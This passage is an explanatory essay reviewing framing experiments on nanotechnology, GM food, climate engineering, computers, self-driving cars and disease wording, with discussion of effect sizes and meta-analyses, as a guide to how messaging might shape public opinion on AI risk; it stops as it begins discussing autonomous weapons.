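# What framing experiments on past technologies predict about public opinion on AI risk

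## What does a framing experiment measure?

In a framing experiment, researchers give different people different descriptions of the same thing, then ask everyone the same questions. If the answers differ, researchers call the difference a framing effect. Psychologists and political scientists have run such experiments for more than four decades. They have tested descriptions of new technologies including nuclear power, computers, genetically modified food, nanotechnology, climate engineering, robots and self-driving cars.

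Artificial intelligence (AI) is the latest on that list. Some researchers and public figures warn that advanced AI could cause severe harm, up to human extinction, and want AI safety policies such as mandatory testing, licensing, shutdown requirements or a pause in development. Other people describe the same systems as ordinary tools or a source of growth. The older experiments offer a way to estimate how much such descriptions change what the public thinks and wants. The accuracy of the estimate depends on what those experiments measured, which is less obvious than their headline results suggest.

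### The standard design

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a warning about crashes changes opinion on self-driving cars. The researcher randomly assigns 600 people to three groups of 200. The control group reads a neutral paragraph explaining what a self-driving car is. The second group reads the same paragraph plus a warning about crashes, and the third reads the neutral paragraph plus a promise of fewer road deaths. Everyone then answers the same questions, usually on a scale from 1 to 7, and the researcher compares the group averages.

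Random assignment allows a causal conclusion. In ordinary life, people who read warnings about a technology may already have disliked it. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, party, prior opinion and every other trait, including those nobody asked about. If the groups' opinions then differ by more than chance would produce, the text must have caused the difference.

A framing experiment needs a control group to show which message changed people's opinions, and many experiments lack one. In *Equivalency Framing of Problems and Policy Solutions*, Sahn, Stoker and Lerman told some Americans that 20% of the country lives too far from a hospital to get adequate emergency care, and told others that 80% lives close enough. The first wording produced more concern. But without a neutral group, the experiment cannot show whether the negative wording raised concern or the positive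 wording lowered it. If both happened, the gap between the two groups is larger than the effect of either wording alone, so a reader comparing two studies should first check whether each one compared a message with a control group or with another message.

The setting also makes the message look more effective than it would be outside the study, because every participant reads it, usually with no reply from an opponent, and most researchers measure its effect within minutes.

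### Emphasis, equivalency and three ways a frame might work

Druckman (2001) gave two examples that still show the range of framing research. Opinion on a Ku Klux Klan rally can depend on whether people hear about free speech or public safety. Preferences among disease policies can depend on whether the outcomes are stated as lives saved or lives lost.

The rally example illustrates an emphasis frame, a message that stresses one consideration among several. It comes from an experiment that Nelson, Oxley and Clawson published in 1997, which *News Framing Effects* (Lecheler and de Vreese, 2019) recounts. Readers of a news story about free speech showed more tolerance for the Klan than readers of a story about disorder.

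The disease example uses equivalency frames, two logically identical wordings of one fact. Quattrone and Tversky ran a cleaner version in 1988, which Sahn and colleagues describe. People chose between two economic policies. Some read that the policies would yield 90% and 95% employment, and others read that they would yield 10% and 5% unemployment. Both groups saw the same inflation figures. The higher-employment policy was chosen by 46% of people who read the employment wording and 64% of those who read the unemployment wording.

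Scholars disagree about whether emphasis frames should count as frames. Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar argued in 2016 that researchers should keep the word "framing" for equivalent wordings. They have a point, because two emphasis messages contain different information, so a reader who changes position may simply have learned something. Lecheler and de Vreese answer that this definition is too narrow, since news reports rarely differ only in whether they state a number as a gain or a loss. Most experiments use the broader definition. Brugman and Burgers coded 372 political framing experiments and found that only 10% involved equivalency frames. Most messages about technology don't have equivalent wordings either. For example, a warning that a machine could cause a mass disaster can't be reworded as a positive message with the same logical content. The effect of such a warning is therefore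 a mixture of learning and emphasis, and it doesn't prove that the audience is irrational.

The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman distinguished three ways either kind of frame could change an opinion. The first is availability. A consideration has to be in a person's memory before it can affect a judgment, and a message can put it there. For example, somebody who has never thought about hackers taking over a car can start to do so. The second is accessibility, where a message brings a dormant consideration to mind at the moment of answering. The third is applicability, where the person weighs the consideration and decides whether it is relevant and strong enough to count.

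These accounts lead to different predictions. If frames work mainly by making new considerations available, they should move opinion most on unfamiliar technologies and lose their force once everyone has heard the argument (researchers call this earlier exposure pretreatment). If they work through accessibility, a familiar argument can still have an effect as a reminder. If they work through applicability, people can understand a message and still dismiss it. In a review of the psychology of framing, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) conclude that framing is powerful but not inevitable, because people can always reframe an issue for themselves or others.

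Equivalency frames seem puzzling on this account because they add no facts. One explanation, which Sahn and colleagues take from earlier work by Sher and McKenzie, is that the choice of wording itself conveys information. For example, sports commentators tend to quote a team's win rate when it is doing well and its loss rate when it is doing badly. Similarly, a listener who hears "20% failed" may reasonably infer that the failure rate is higher than usual.

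### Agent, tool, economic and catastrophic frames

Four kinds of description recur in public argument about AI, and each has older counterparts. Self-driving cars can illustrate all four.

An agent frame describes a technology as something that acts, decides or wants, as in "the car decided to brake". A tool frame describes it as an instrument that people use, as in "the driver used the car's automatic braking". An economic frame concerns jobs, prices, growth or national competitiveness, and it can be positive, such as a promise of cheaper transport, or negative, such as a warning that truck drivers will lose their work. A catastrophic frame is a message that the technology could cause mass death, irreversible harm or human extinction, for instance through an attack that takes over every car in a country at once.

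Most earlier researchers used different terms. They wrote about risk and benefit messages, anthropomorphism (attributing human traits to things), or frames specific to one issue. Only the economic frame closely matches a standard term. Lecheler and de Vreese list "economic consequences" among the generic frames, which journalists apply to many topics.

Older studies can be classified by the words that differed between the randomly assigned groups. If one group read that a robot "chose" a route and another read that an operator set it, the experiment compares an agent frame with a tool frame, whatever its title. If every group read about a thinking machine and only the sentence on unemployment varied, the experiment tests an economic frame. If a single text warned of both lost jobs and extinction, the experiment measures their combined effect and can't provide evidence for the effect of either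 warning alone. A warning of limited harm, such as a skin reaction to a new material, is an ordinary risk message rather than a catastrophic one, but it is useful for judging how much warnings influence people in general.

### Worry, support for the technology and support for controls

Researchers also differ in what they ask after the message. They may ask about worry over a technology, support for it, or support for controlling it, and summaries often blur the answers together. Someone who worries about self-driving cars may still want to own one, or may oppose regulation because they trust carmakers, or distrust government, more than they fear the cars.

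In experiments by Sahn and colleagues, the wording of a problem affected how people felt about it and how serious they thought it was more than the priority they thought government should give it. In January 2020 the researchers surveyed 3,510 people from a nationally representative American panel about hospital access, school completion, drinking water and debris in fish. On seven-point scales, negative wording raised anger by 0.67 points relative to positive wording, worry by 0.47, perceived seriousness by 0.48 and government priority by 0.28. On drinking water, the difference in government priority was 0.04 points, which is effectively zero.

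Other respondents in the same survey read a text that stated the problem in negative or positive terms and then described a $10-billion-a-year program as reducing the bad outcome or increasing the good one. Support for the program differed by at most 0.24 points between the two versions, often in the opposite direction from the one predicted. Each issue had only about 430 respondents, too few to rule out a small effect, and the program's cost and other details may have influenced respondents more than the wording did. Still, a large effect on policy support is unlikely, because the wording made little difference on any of the four issues.

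*Comparing the Emotional Impact of Thematic Versus Episodic Framing in Visualization Text* (2026), an experiment on gun control, found a similar result with a different kind of frame. Episodic framing, which describes particular cases, produced stronger negative emotion than thematic framing, which describes the general pattern. Average support for gun control afterwards was 4.11 in the episodic group and 4.06 in both thematic groups, a difference well within chance. A further analysis found that the frame affected support indirectly, through emotion, but the estimated effect was only 0.013 points. A message can therefore upset people, and being upset can slightly increase their support for a law, without a visible change in overall support.

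A study showing more fear of AI is evidence about fear, so predicting support for mandatory testing or a pause requires a study that measured support for those policies.

### How to read an effect size

Take an invented experiment on licensing for self-driving cars. The control group's support averages 4.0 on a seven-point scale, and the group that read a warning averages 4.5. Whether half a point is a lot depends on how widely people's answers spread, which the standard deviation measures. If that is 1.8 points, the effect size d is the gap divided by the spread:

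d = (4.5 − 4.0) / 1.8 = 0.28

The figure of 1.8 is realistic. It is about the spread of the worry answers that Sahn and colleagues collected.

We can turn d into percentages by assuming that answers follow a bell curve and counting everyone above the midpoint of the scale as in favour. If 50% of the control group is in favour, shifting the whole curve upward by 0.28 standard deviations raises that to 61%, a gain of 11 percentage points. The same d adds fewer points when most people already agree, raising 80% to 87% and 95% to 97%. On a real scale, d itself also shrinks because people who already answer 7 cannot give a higher answer, which is called a ceiling effect.

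Even with the 11-point gain, the two groups are mostly alike. In a random pair with one person from each group, the one who read the warning is more supportive about 58% of the time. The average also doesn't show whose views changed. Everyone may have shifted by half a point, or a quarter of the group may have shifted by two points.

By convention, researchers call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Benchmarks drawn from actual results are similar. The blog post *Effect sizes in political science* cites a 2021 analysis by Lovakov and Agadullina of 12,170 correlations, which put small, medium and large correlations at 0.12, 0.24 and 0.41, or d values of roughly 0.24, 0.49 and 0.90 for two groups of equal size.

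### The benchmark from 138 experiments

*Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) provides the best single benchmark for political framing. This meta-analysis pools the results of 138 experiments with 64,083 participants. The table gives its averages with the bell-curve conversion.

| What the researchers measured | Average d | Share above the midpoint if it starts at 50% | If it starts at 80% |
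|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 0.47 | 68% | 91% |
| Attitudes | 0.41 | 66% | 89% |
| Effects when frames compete | 0.18 | 57% | 85% |
| Behaviour | 0.11 | 54% | 83% |

Frames change feelings slightly more than attitudes, and they change both far more than behaviour. When people also see an opposing frame, the average effect is 0.18, less than half the overall average for attitudes. The lower figure is probably a more realistic starting point for a contested subject like AI, though these averages cover political issues in general and new technologies may differ.

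No later meta-analysis seems to have directly revised these figures, but pooled results from neighbouring fields are similar in size. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* combined 146 experiments on positive and negative wordings of moral questions and found a d of 0.50 for designs that compared separate groups of people.

Averages like these can be too high if journals prefer striking results and researchers leave null findings unpublished, a problem known as publication bias. The meta-analysis of moral judgments found signs of it, and correcting for it lowered the estimate. Registered replications are a better test because researchers commit to the plan before they see any data. *Z-Curve Plot* (2025) reanalysed 55 estimates from registered replications of framing in decision-making. The pooled effect was 0.44 on a measure nearly identical to d, with no sign of publication bias.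 So selective publishing does not explain framing effects of this size, at least for decision problems. This is less certain for emphasis frames about politics.

Small samples make the problem worse. Arel-Bundock, Briggs and colleagues (2022), in *Quantitative Political Science Research is Greatly Underpowered*, collected over 16,000 statistical tests from about 2,000 articles. They estimated that the median analysis had about a 10% chance of detecting an effect of the size that its own literature reports. Framing experiments may do better than the median, but a researcher needs about 200 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a d of 0.28, and nearly 500 per group for a d of 0.18. With 50 people per group, an estimated effect has to reach about 0.39 to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 0.18, every significant result in the right direction from a study that small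 will overstate it at least twofold.

Claims about subgroups are even less reliable. Fesenfeld, Beiser-McGrath and colleagues (2024) surveyed framing researchers and found that null results were typically published only alongside significant ones. They also reanalysed ten studies on whether climate frames affect partisans differently. When they accounted for interactions that the original models had left out, the reported differences often did not hold up.

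## How far did risk and benefit messages move opinion on nanotechnology, GM food and climate engineering?

If frames work mainly by giving people considerations they have never thought about, they should have the largest effects on technologies that hardly anyone knows. In a representative 2004 phone survey cited in *Framing effects on risk perception* (2008), about 80% of Americans had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. Climate engineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to offset global warming, was no better known a decade later. Genetically modified (GM) food was more familiar. In a 2005 survey cited in Flagg's review *Nanotechnology and the Public* (2005), 66% of Americans said they were very or somewhat familiar with GM food, compared with 42% for nanotechnology.

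In experiments on nanotechnology, GM food and climate engineering, risk and benefit messages changed opinions, though often only modestly. Risk messages usually had more effect than benefit messages.

### Nanotechnology in 2004

Cobb (2005), in *Framing Effects on Public Opinion about Nanotechnology*, reported an experiment within that same phone survey of 1,536 adults. Interviewers read people a short definition of nanotechnology. Some then heard about its possible health benefits, its health risks or other kinds of risk, while others heard general claims about the merits of science.

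Flagg reports that after people were given a definition of nanotechnology, but before they heard any argument about it, 83% were very or somewhat hopeful about it and 74% were not worried. Hearing about health risks made people less hopeful and hearing about health benefits made them less angry, by 9 to 10% in each case. The risk messages also led people to see nanotechnology as riskier, but not to conclude that its risks outweighed its benefits. About half of those who heard about health benefits thought the benefits outweighed the risks, compared with four in ten across the survey. No message changed attitudes to the technology by more than about 10%.

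Trust in companies seems to have changed more. About half of Americans had little trust in the industry's business leaders to protect people from the risks, compared with about three-quarters of those who heard about risks unrelated to health. Flagg gives only round fractions, so the exact size of the change is uncertain, but a warning may damage an industry's reputation more than its product's.

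Cobb also found that specific risks and benefits influenced people more than general claims about science did. This may be because most adults already have a view of science, so they learn nothing new from praise for scientific progress but are less likely to have heard that tiny particles might detect or cause disease.

Longer readings produced larger changes. In focus groups that Flagg reviewed, participants read four or five pages on nanotechnology, its uses and the agencies that regulate it. The share who thought the benefits would exceed the risks rose from 16% before the reading to 41% afterwards. Before the reading, 65% were uncertain. There was no control group, and participants also heard each other talk, so the change can't all be credited to the reading. Still, many people who say "don't know" will form an opinion once they have some information.

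A product's purpose may affect opinion more than a general statement of its risks. NC State University reported that, in a later experiment on medical nanotechnology, describing the technology as therapy rather than enhancement led to much greater public support for it and more support for insurance coverage of the treatments. These are different uses, so people who favour one over the other are not just responding to wording. A picture of the technology made no significant overall difference. Pew Charitable Trusts (2009) described an experiment with some 1,800 Americans in which people's cultural values also affected their responses to nanotechnology.

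### An exit poll on nanotubes and GM food

James Druckman and Toby Bolsen found larger effects in an exit poll, published in 2011 as *Framing, Motivated Reasoning, and Opinions about Emergent Technologies*. On Election Day 2008, they surveyed 621 voters in Cook County, Illinois, about GM food and carbon nanotubes, which are microscopic cylinders of carbon with possible uses in solar cells.

Druckman and Bolsen wrote nine versions of the text for each technology. Each voter read a benefit message, a risk message, both or neither, and each message came with or without a supporting scientific finding. For nanotubes, the benefit was cheaper and more plentiful energy, and the risk was harm to human health. The finding supporting the risk message was that mice injected with large amounts of nanotubes had reacted as they do to asbestos.

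Benefit messages raised support for nanotubes by 8.5% to 12.1% relative to the control group, and health-risk messages lowered it by 15.5% to 24.1%. For GM food, benefit messages raised support by 6.8% to 8.9% and risk messages lowered it by 11.2% to 21.2%. These figures are changes in average support, not in the percentage of people who supported the technology.

The effects on GM food were only about a fifth smaller than those on nanotubes, even though GM food had been in the news for years. Familiarity may therefore weaken a message without eliminating its effect. Two technologies are too few to settle this, and the messages about them differed.

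Adding a scientific finding did not make a message stronger. Voters who read the bare claim about health moved about as far as voters who also read supporting evidence. This counts against the hope that better evidence will win an argument about a new technology. But each version had only about 70 readers, so two versions had to differ by about a third of a standard deviation for the gap to be statistically significant. Druckman and Bolsen could therefore have missed a modest benefit from the evidence. They also gave readers very little evidence, only a one-sentence finding.

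When voters read a benefit message and a risk message together, their support was close to the control group's. This is a little surprising, because the risk message had the larger effect when each was read alone. If the two effects had simply added up, support for nanotubes would have been roughly 10% below the control group's. Perhaps people discount both claims when they see that there is a dispute. The groups were also small, so the experiment may have missed a remaining drop in support.

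About ten days later, Druckman and Bolsen went back to respondents with new factual information. By then, many people had formed an opinion, and they tended to find facts that supported it more convincing than facts that went against it, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. Someone with good grounds for thinking a material safe should look hard at a study that says otherwise, but few of these voters can have had good grounds, since most had probably known almost nothing about nanotubes two weeks earlier. An early message could therefore also affect how people judge later evidence, by helping to form the opinion they bring to it.

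The sample was more liberal and better educated than the American public. Random assignment makes the comparisons between versions fair, but the same messages might move other people more or less. The exit poll's largest effect, 24.1%, was more than twice the biggest change in attitudes to the technology in Cobb's national survey. Differences between the two samples may explain part of that gap, as may differences in the messages, the questions or the format, since Cobb's respondents listened on the phone while the voters read.

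### Comparing climate engineering to trees and volcanoes

Research on climate engineering began with a subtler message, the comparison to nature. Scientists often explain the technology this way. They may call a machine that captures carbon dioxide an "artificial tree", or compare particles that reflect sunlight to volcanic haze. These comparisons don't explicitly claim any benefit, but they may still make the technology more appealing because many people trust natural things more than industrial ones.

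In *Like artificial trees?*, Corner and Pidgeon (2014) tested two descriptions of climate engineering on 412 people in the United Kingdom in the summer of 2013. Fewer than 2% said they knew a fair amount or a great deal about the subject. Everyone read a factsheet that warned of serious side effects, such as changes in rainfall, and ended with a quotation from an invented atmospheric scientist. In one version the scientist spoke of artificial trees and imitating a volcano, and in the other of "large industrial machinery" and injecting particles into the atmosphere.

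Support was slightly higher among people who read about trees and volcanoes, with a d of about 0.21 based on the reported test statistic. The difference only just reached statistical significance, and Corner and Pidgeon found no significant effect when they tested their three general attitude questions together. As the researchers acknowledge, "injection" has medical associations, and heavy machinery is an unappealing image, so the industrial wording of the comparison text may account for part of the difference.

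Corner and Pidgeon's experiment changed only a few words, so they argue that such comparisons probably have a much greater effect in everyday conversation. That is possible, but people in everyday life also miss messages, ignore them and hear opposing ones.

People's own beliefs predicted their support much better than the wording did, which alone accounted for about 1% of the variation. When the researchers added three questions on climate engineering and nature to a model that already included age, values and climate scepticism, the share explained rose from 8% to 43%. But one of those questions was whether humans "should not be manipulating nature in this way", which is close to asking whether people oppose climate engineering. Nautilus' *How Our Attraction to Natural Fixes Can Stymie Climate Progress* describes a newer survey in which 1,000 Americans rated ten responses to climate change,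 including on how natural they seemed. Surveys like this can show that people who consider a technology natural tend to like it, but not that calling it natural will change anybody's mind.

Mahajan, Tingley and Wagner (2018), in *Fast, cheap, and imperfect?*, found that making solar geoengineering sound more or less natural did not change Americans' support for using or researching it. Solar geoengineering is a form of climate engineering that cools the planet by reflecting sunlight. The study surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,000 people in October and November 2016, and each person read one of three descriptions that differed in how natural the technology sounded.

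Sample size doesn't easily explain the conflict with the British result. With three groups of about 333 people, the American researchers had roughly a three-in-four chance of detecting an effect as large as the British one. The questions may have contributed. Mahajan and colleagues asked people to agree or disagree with statements on a four-point scale, and they suspect that some respondents tend to agree with any statement in a survey. Overall, 67% supported use and 81% supported research, so a natural description had limited room to raise support for research, although an unnatural one had plenty of room to lower it. The British factsheet also combined carbon capture with sunlight reflection, and the tree comparison may have worked where the volcano comparison did not. Together, the two experiments suggest an effect that is small at best.

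Baum, Fritz and colleagues (2024), in *Like diamonds in the sky?*, showed media-style reports to nationally representative samples in Mexico, the United Kingdom and the United States, 3,013 people in total. The reports described activities involving stratospheric aerosol injection, which means spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, and varied where the activity took place, who ran it, and its scale and purpose. These details had a limited effect, although there was some evidence that people preferred universities to start-up companies for running the activity. Support was generally higher in Mexico. Because the reports did not vary the dangers or advantages described, the study provides little evidence of how people would respond to a direct warning.

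### Warnings and promises about solar geoengineering research

Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland (2022) tested direct warnings and promises in *How Negative Frames Can Undermine Public Support for Studying Solar Geoengineering*. They surveyed 1,075 Americans in July 2021, with quotas for party, gender, race and region. Two months earlier, the US National Academies had recommended that the country spend $200 million over five years on a solar geoengineering research program.

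Each person read one of eight versions of a short news article. The control version only defined solar geoengineering. The benefit version had the headline "Top American scientists recommend studying solar geoengineering" and said that the technology could be a fast, effective and fairly cheap way to buy time. The risk version called the same recommendation controversial and said that other scientists feared changes in rainfall, threats to wildlife, droughts, famines and damage to the ozone layer. A fourth version contained both arguments. The other four combined the benefit or risk text with a paragraph that either praised scientific research or warned that politics can distort it.

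The researchers measured support by averaging answers to two seven-point questions about whether the United States should fund the research and whether its consequences would be good or bad. They measured anxiety on a five-point scale. The table shows how the versions with the clearest results differed from the control group.

| Version | Readers | Support for research | Belief that the technology will be used | Anxiety |
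|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits only | 131 | No significant change | No significant change | −0.31 |
| Risks only | 134 | −0.85 | −0.70 | +0.29 |
| Benefits and risks | 136 | −0.60 | −0.50 | +0.35 |
| Risks, with a warning about politics | 128 | −0.88 | −0.84 | +0.38 |

The benefit text calmed people slightly but didn't make them more supportive. The risk text lowered support by 0.85 points. If answers varied about as much as the worry answers in the survey by Sahn and colleagues, that is a standardized effect (d) of about 0.47, a little above the average for attitudes in Amsalem and Zoizner's pooled results.

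The measure probably inflates that figure, because half of it covers the consequences of the research and the risk text lists bad consequences. People who read that text could rate the consequences as worse while changing their minds less about funding. The experiment also did not measure support for regulating a technology, which is different from opposition to a research program.

People who read both arguments were still 0.60 points less supportive than the control group. Bolsen and colleagues had predicted that the two arguments would cancel out, as opposing messages had in the exit poll. The groups, of about 130 people each, were too small to establish that the benefit text offset any of the loss.

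The paragraph about scientific research worked better. It told readers that research helps people make more informed decisions and would help establish whether solar geoengineering should be considered at all. When it accompanied the risk text, the loss of support was less than half as large, and anxiety did not rise. Perhaps this is because somebody who fears droughts and famines gets little comfort from hearing that the technology is cheap, but may accept studying it as a sensible way to find out how dangerous it is.

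The paragraph about politics did not significantly increase the risk text's effect. The study also found no difference in how Democrats, Republicans and independents responded, but each experimental group had so few people of each affiliation that it could have missed moderate differences.

### Do warnings outweigh promises of equal strength?

In the exit poll, risk messages moved support about twice as far as benefit messages. In the 2021 experiment, only the risk message moved support. In Cobb's survey, however, health risks and health benefits changed people's feelings by similar amounts. Warnings had more effect in most of the comparisons, but showing that a warning has more effect than an equally strong promise is harder, because researchers have to decide what counts as equally strong.

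Before the survey, Bolsen and colleagues asked 102 people recruited online to rate the two texts. On a seven-point scale of effectiveness, the benefit text scored 4.92 and the risk text 4.81. The raters also judged how strongly each text supported or opposed the research. The benefit text was 1.62 points on the supportive side of the midpoint and the risk text was 1.09 points on the opposing side, so the benefit text was, if anything, more one-sided. Average support in the control group was near the middle of the scale, so a ceiling effect doesn't explain why the benefit text failed to raise support either.

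But texts with equal ratings can describe unequal stakes. One text presented the technology as a cheap way to buy time, while the other described a risk of famine, and a reasonable person could give more weight to famine without any general bias toward bad news. Everyone had also already read in the control text that the technology could cool the planet, which is its main benefit, so the benefit text had little to add, whereas the dangers were news to most readers. The headlines differed too, since one mentioned "top American scientists" and the other described their report as controversial. And people who read both arguments always read the risks last, which may have made the risks easier to recall.

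A second experiment gave the benefits more space. Bolsen, Palm and Luke (2023), in *Public Response to Solar Geoengineering*, first analysed 71 American news articles from 2014 to 2022 to find the arguments that journalists actually use about sunlight reflection. Discussion of how risky it might be appeared in 87% of them. The researchers then used common arguments from the articles to write messages about stratospheric aerosol injection, and tested them in October 2022. (The lead researcher's team later ran a similar experiment on AI.)

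The positive message described the technology as safe, cheap and comparable to a volcano, and said it could reduce severe storms and habitat loss. It raised support by just over a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. A negative message, which called the technology unproven, unpredictable and open to misuse, lowered support by 1.04 points. A more emotional version lowered it only slightly more, by 1.17 points. That version mentioned "rogue actors" and plans to "hack the planet", suggested that oil companies might back the idea for profit, and alluded to Hansel and Gretel. Effects on support for research were smaller but followed the same pattern, with the two negative messages lowering it by nearly three-quarters of a point and 0.93 points respectively.

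Here the plain warning had about four times the effect of the promise. That ratio can't measure a general bias toward negative information, because the researchers chose realistic arguments instead of matching them for strength. But it may be a fair guide to how people respond to the arguments they actually encounter. For many new technologies, the available warnings may be more striking than the promises.

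People who read the positive message were more likely to agree that the technology would be fast and cost-effective and that it could reduce droughts and damaging storms, but they were no less worried about side effects or threats to national security. The negative messages changed beliefs more widely. They increased agreement with all four critical statements in the survey and reduced agreement with most of the favourable ones. This suggests one reason a warning could have more effect than a promise. People who come to think a technology is dangerous may also doubt its advantages, while those who accept that it is cheap can still think it dangerous.

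An endorsement from scientists did not raise support on its own. Five days after the first survey, Bolsen and colleagues told some participants from the control group that top American scientists recommended studying the technology. These people became less likely to expect dangerous side effects, but no more supportive of the technology, of research into it or of a proposed balloon test. Among people who had read the positive message in the first survey, the same endorsement went with higher support for research and for the test. One favourable message raised support at first, but five days later support for research was higher only among people who had also read a second.

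## Does it matter whether a machine is described as an agent or a tool?

A risk or benefit message states how a technology might harm or help readers. Agent and tool frames are less direct. For example, "the car decided to brake" may make the car sound clever, or capable of deciding not to brake, without stating any risk or benefit.

Research on computers, cars, diseases and weapons suggests that describing something as an agent can make people more trusting or more afraid, but the label alone often changes very little.

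### Two beliefs about computers

In 1970, Lee published a national survey of what Americans thought of the "electronic computer". Their answers reflected two beliefs, one that the computer is a beneficial tool and the other that it is an autonomous thinking machine, which inspired awe and a sense of inferiority. *Attitudes toward Technology as Predictors of Online Catalog Usage* (Noble and O'Connor, 1986) reports that the two beliefs were independent.

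The two beliefs were independent, meaning that how strongly someone held one did not predict how strongly they held the other. A campaign could therefore convince people that computers are useful tools without making them less uneasy about thinking machines. If the beliefs had been opposites, the same campaign would also have reduced the unease. A researcher who asked only about usefulness would not notice that the unease remained.

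Creative Computing's *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (1976) suggests that many people held both kinds of belief. Of 300 adults, 72.6% agreed that computers are "a tool just like a hammer or lathe", and 91.6% agreed that a person today cannot escape their influence. At least 64% must therefore have agreed with both statements, although few people would describe the influence of a hammer as inescapable.

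In 1983, Morrison surveyed students at one Australian university and found more unease than Lee had. The students expressed much concern that computers would take jobs, dehumanize society and control people's lives. These fears accounted for the largest share of the differences between their answers, as the belief that computers were a beneficial tool had in Lee's survey. Lee's sample was national and American, so comparing the two surveys can't show whether the public had turned against computers.

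Noble and O'Connor surveyed users of a new computer catalogue at the same university's library in 1984 and analysed 271 responses. They also found one cluster of distrustful answers and one of favourable answers, but their statistical method forces the clusters to be uncorrelated, so it can't confirm Lee's finding that they are independent. The statement that computers "have their own minds", which users can't alter, clearly belonged to the distrustful cluster. The statement that computers make important decisions better than people was linked weakly, and about equally, to both clusters, so people who see a machine as a good decision-maker may either like it or fear it. Whatever they thought of computers in general, 95.6% of respondents accepted the catalogue.

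All of these are surveys, not experiments, so they can't show whether describing a computer differently would have changed anyone's beliefs.

### A self-driving car called Iris

In *The Mind in the Machine*, Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014) randomly assigned 100 people to one of three versions of a car in a driving simulator. One group drove a normal car. A second used a car that could control its own steering and speed, while an experimenter explained its features. The third used the same autonomous car, but it had a name (Iris), a gender and a recorded human voice that gave nearly the same explanations.

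Everyone drove a first course for about six minutes and then rated the car. On the second course, another vehicle pulled out and hit them. The researchers had designed the crash to be practically unavoidable and clearly the other driver's fault. They measured the change in each person's heart rate, and 42 students watched videos of the drivers and rated how startled each one looked. Participants then judged how much blame and punishment their own car, its designers and its manufacturer deserved.

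The table shows average results. The first row uses a scale from 0 to 10. The other rows show standardized scores, where zero is the average across all participants.

| Measure | Normal car | Autonomous car | Autonomous car called Iris |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far the car seemed to have a mind | 2.63 | 5.86 | 7.30 |
| Trust reported in the questionnaire | −0.60 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Calmness in the crash | −0.23 | −0.35 | 0.39 |
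| Blame for the car and its makers | −0.60 | 0.47 | 0.11 |

People trusted Iris more than the unnamed autonomous car on a measure that combined questionnaire answers with physical reactions (d = 0.48). Most of the evidence for this came from how calm people were in the crash, because the questionnaire answers alone did not differ significantly between the two autonomous cars. People also blamed Iris less (d = 0.44).

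People trusted the car that seemed most like a person the most, which contradicts the idea that people always find agency frightening. However, they blamed both autonomous cars more than the car they drove themselves. Autonomy alone raised blame a great deal, and adding a name, gender and voice removed about a third of the increase. Waytz and colleagues argue that people blame a competent driver less when somebody else causes a crash. They did not test a crash that was the autonomous car's fault, where a car that seems thoughtful might get more blame.

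The experiment was small, and General Motors helped fund it. It also changed the car's design rather than its description. Participants sat in the simulator while the car drove competently, which is very different from reading a news article that calls a car "she".

In *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2023) showed 206 people in the United Kingdom illustrated stories about six road incidents. Half read that an advanced computer system with an impeccable safety record was driving, and half read that an experienced human was. The incidents were otherwise identical. In five of the six, people blamed the computer more than the human and trusted it less.

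The sixth incident, which involved a bus, produced the opposite result. A follow-up experiment suggested that this was because people expect a human driver to be better than a computer at noticing certain clues that an accident is coming, and so judge a human who misses them more harshly. The researchers conclude that people judge each kind of driver by what they think it should be good at, rather than simply holding machines to a higher standard. However, the two versions differed in whether a computer or a person was driving, rather than in how they described the same car.

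### When a disease "strikes"

Health researchers have come closer to testing agent wording on its own, because they can describe the same event in two ways. "The virus infects people" and "people catch the virus" describe the same infection, but the first makes the virus the actor. The table gives examples from four experiments.

| Threat | The threat acts | People act | Wording with more effect |
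|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | "H1N1 can strike" | "People can contract H1N1" | The threat acts |
| Human papillomavirus (HPV) | "HPV can infect your child" | "Your child can get HPV" | The threat acts |
| Colon cancer | "Cancer developed in me" | "I developed cancer" | People act |
| Antibiotic-resistant bacteria | Bacteria "prey on people" | People "pick up" bacteria | People act |

In the H1N1 experiment, which McGlone and colleagues published in 2013, wording that made the virus the actor led people to see the flu as more severe, feel more susceptible to it and express a stronger intention to get vaccinated. Dragojevic and colleagues reported in 2014 that people assigned more responsibility to radon, a radioactive gas that can collect in houses, when the wording made it the actor.

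McGlone, Stephens and colleagues (2024), in *Multiple Messaging Strategies for Increasing HPV Vaccination Intentions*, explain such results by what each wording suggests. Saying that a virus infects people makes it seem like a predator pursuing prey, while saying that people catch a virus suggests that they could have controlled their contact with it. The researchers tested both wordings in text-message reminders sent to 1,663 parents in the United States and Mexico. Making the virus the actor had a small but statistically significant effect on parents' intention to vaccinate their children.

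The result was reversed for colon cancer. UC Davis' *Language shapes perception* reports that people felt more susceptible when they read "I developed cancer" than "Cancer developed in me". Zhang, Jia and McGlone (2022) found another reversal in *Communicating Antibiotic Resistance via Linguistic Agency Assignment*. Among 449 Americans recruited online, those who read that humans pick up resistant bacteria intended more strongly to use antibiotics carefully than those who read that the bacteria prey on humans.

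The three researchers suggest that the source of the threat explains the difference. Flu and radon come from outside the body, so describing them as attackers makes sense. Cancer develops from a person's own cells, and antibiotic resistance comes partly from people misusing medicine. But the researchers proposed this explanation to make sense of mixed results, and the experiments also differed in what they asked people to do. A vaccine protects against an attacker, but someone who reads that bacteria prey on people may not see how their own use of antibiotics is relevant.

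Only one of the experiments they review measured support for public policy. In 2019, McGlynn and McGlone compared messages that made either obesity or people the actor. When people were the actor, readers assigned more responsibility to individuals and supported public policies more. Describing a threat as the actor may therefore not always increase support for rules. Rules apply to people and organisations, so a sentence about what people do may make a stronger case for rules.

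### "Killer robots" and "autonomous weapons"

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human input. Campaigners for a ban call them "killer robots", and critics have accused the campaigners of scaring the public with that name.

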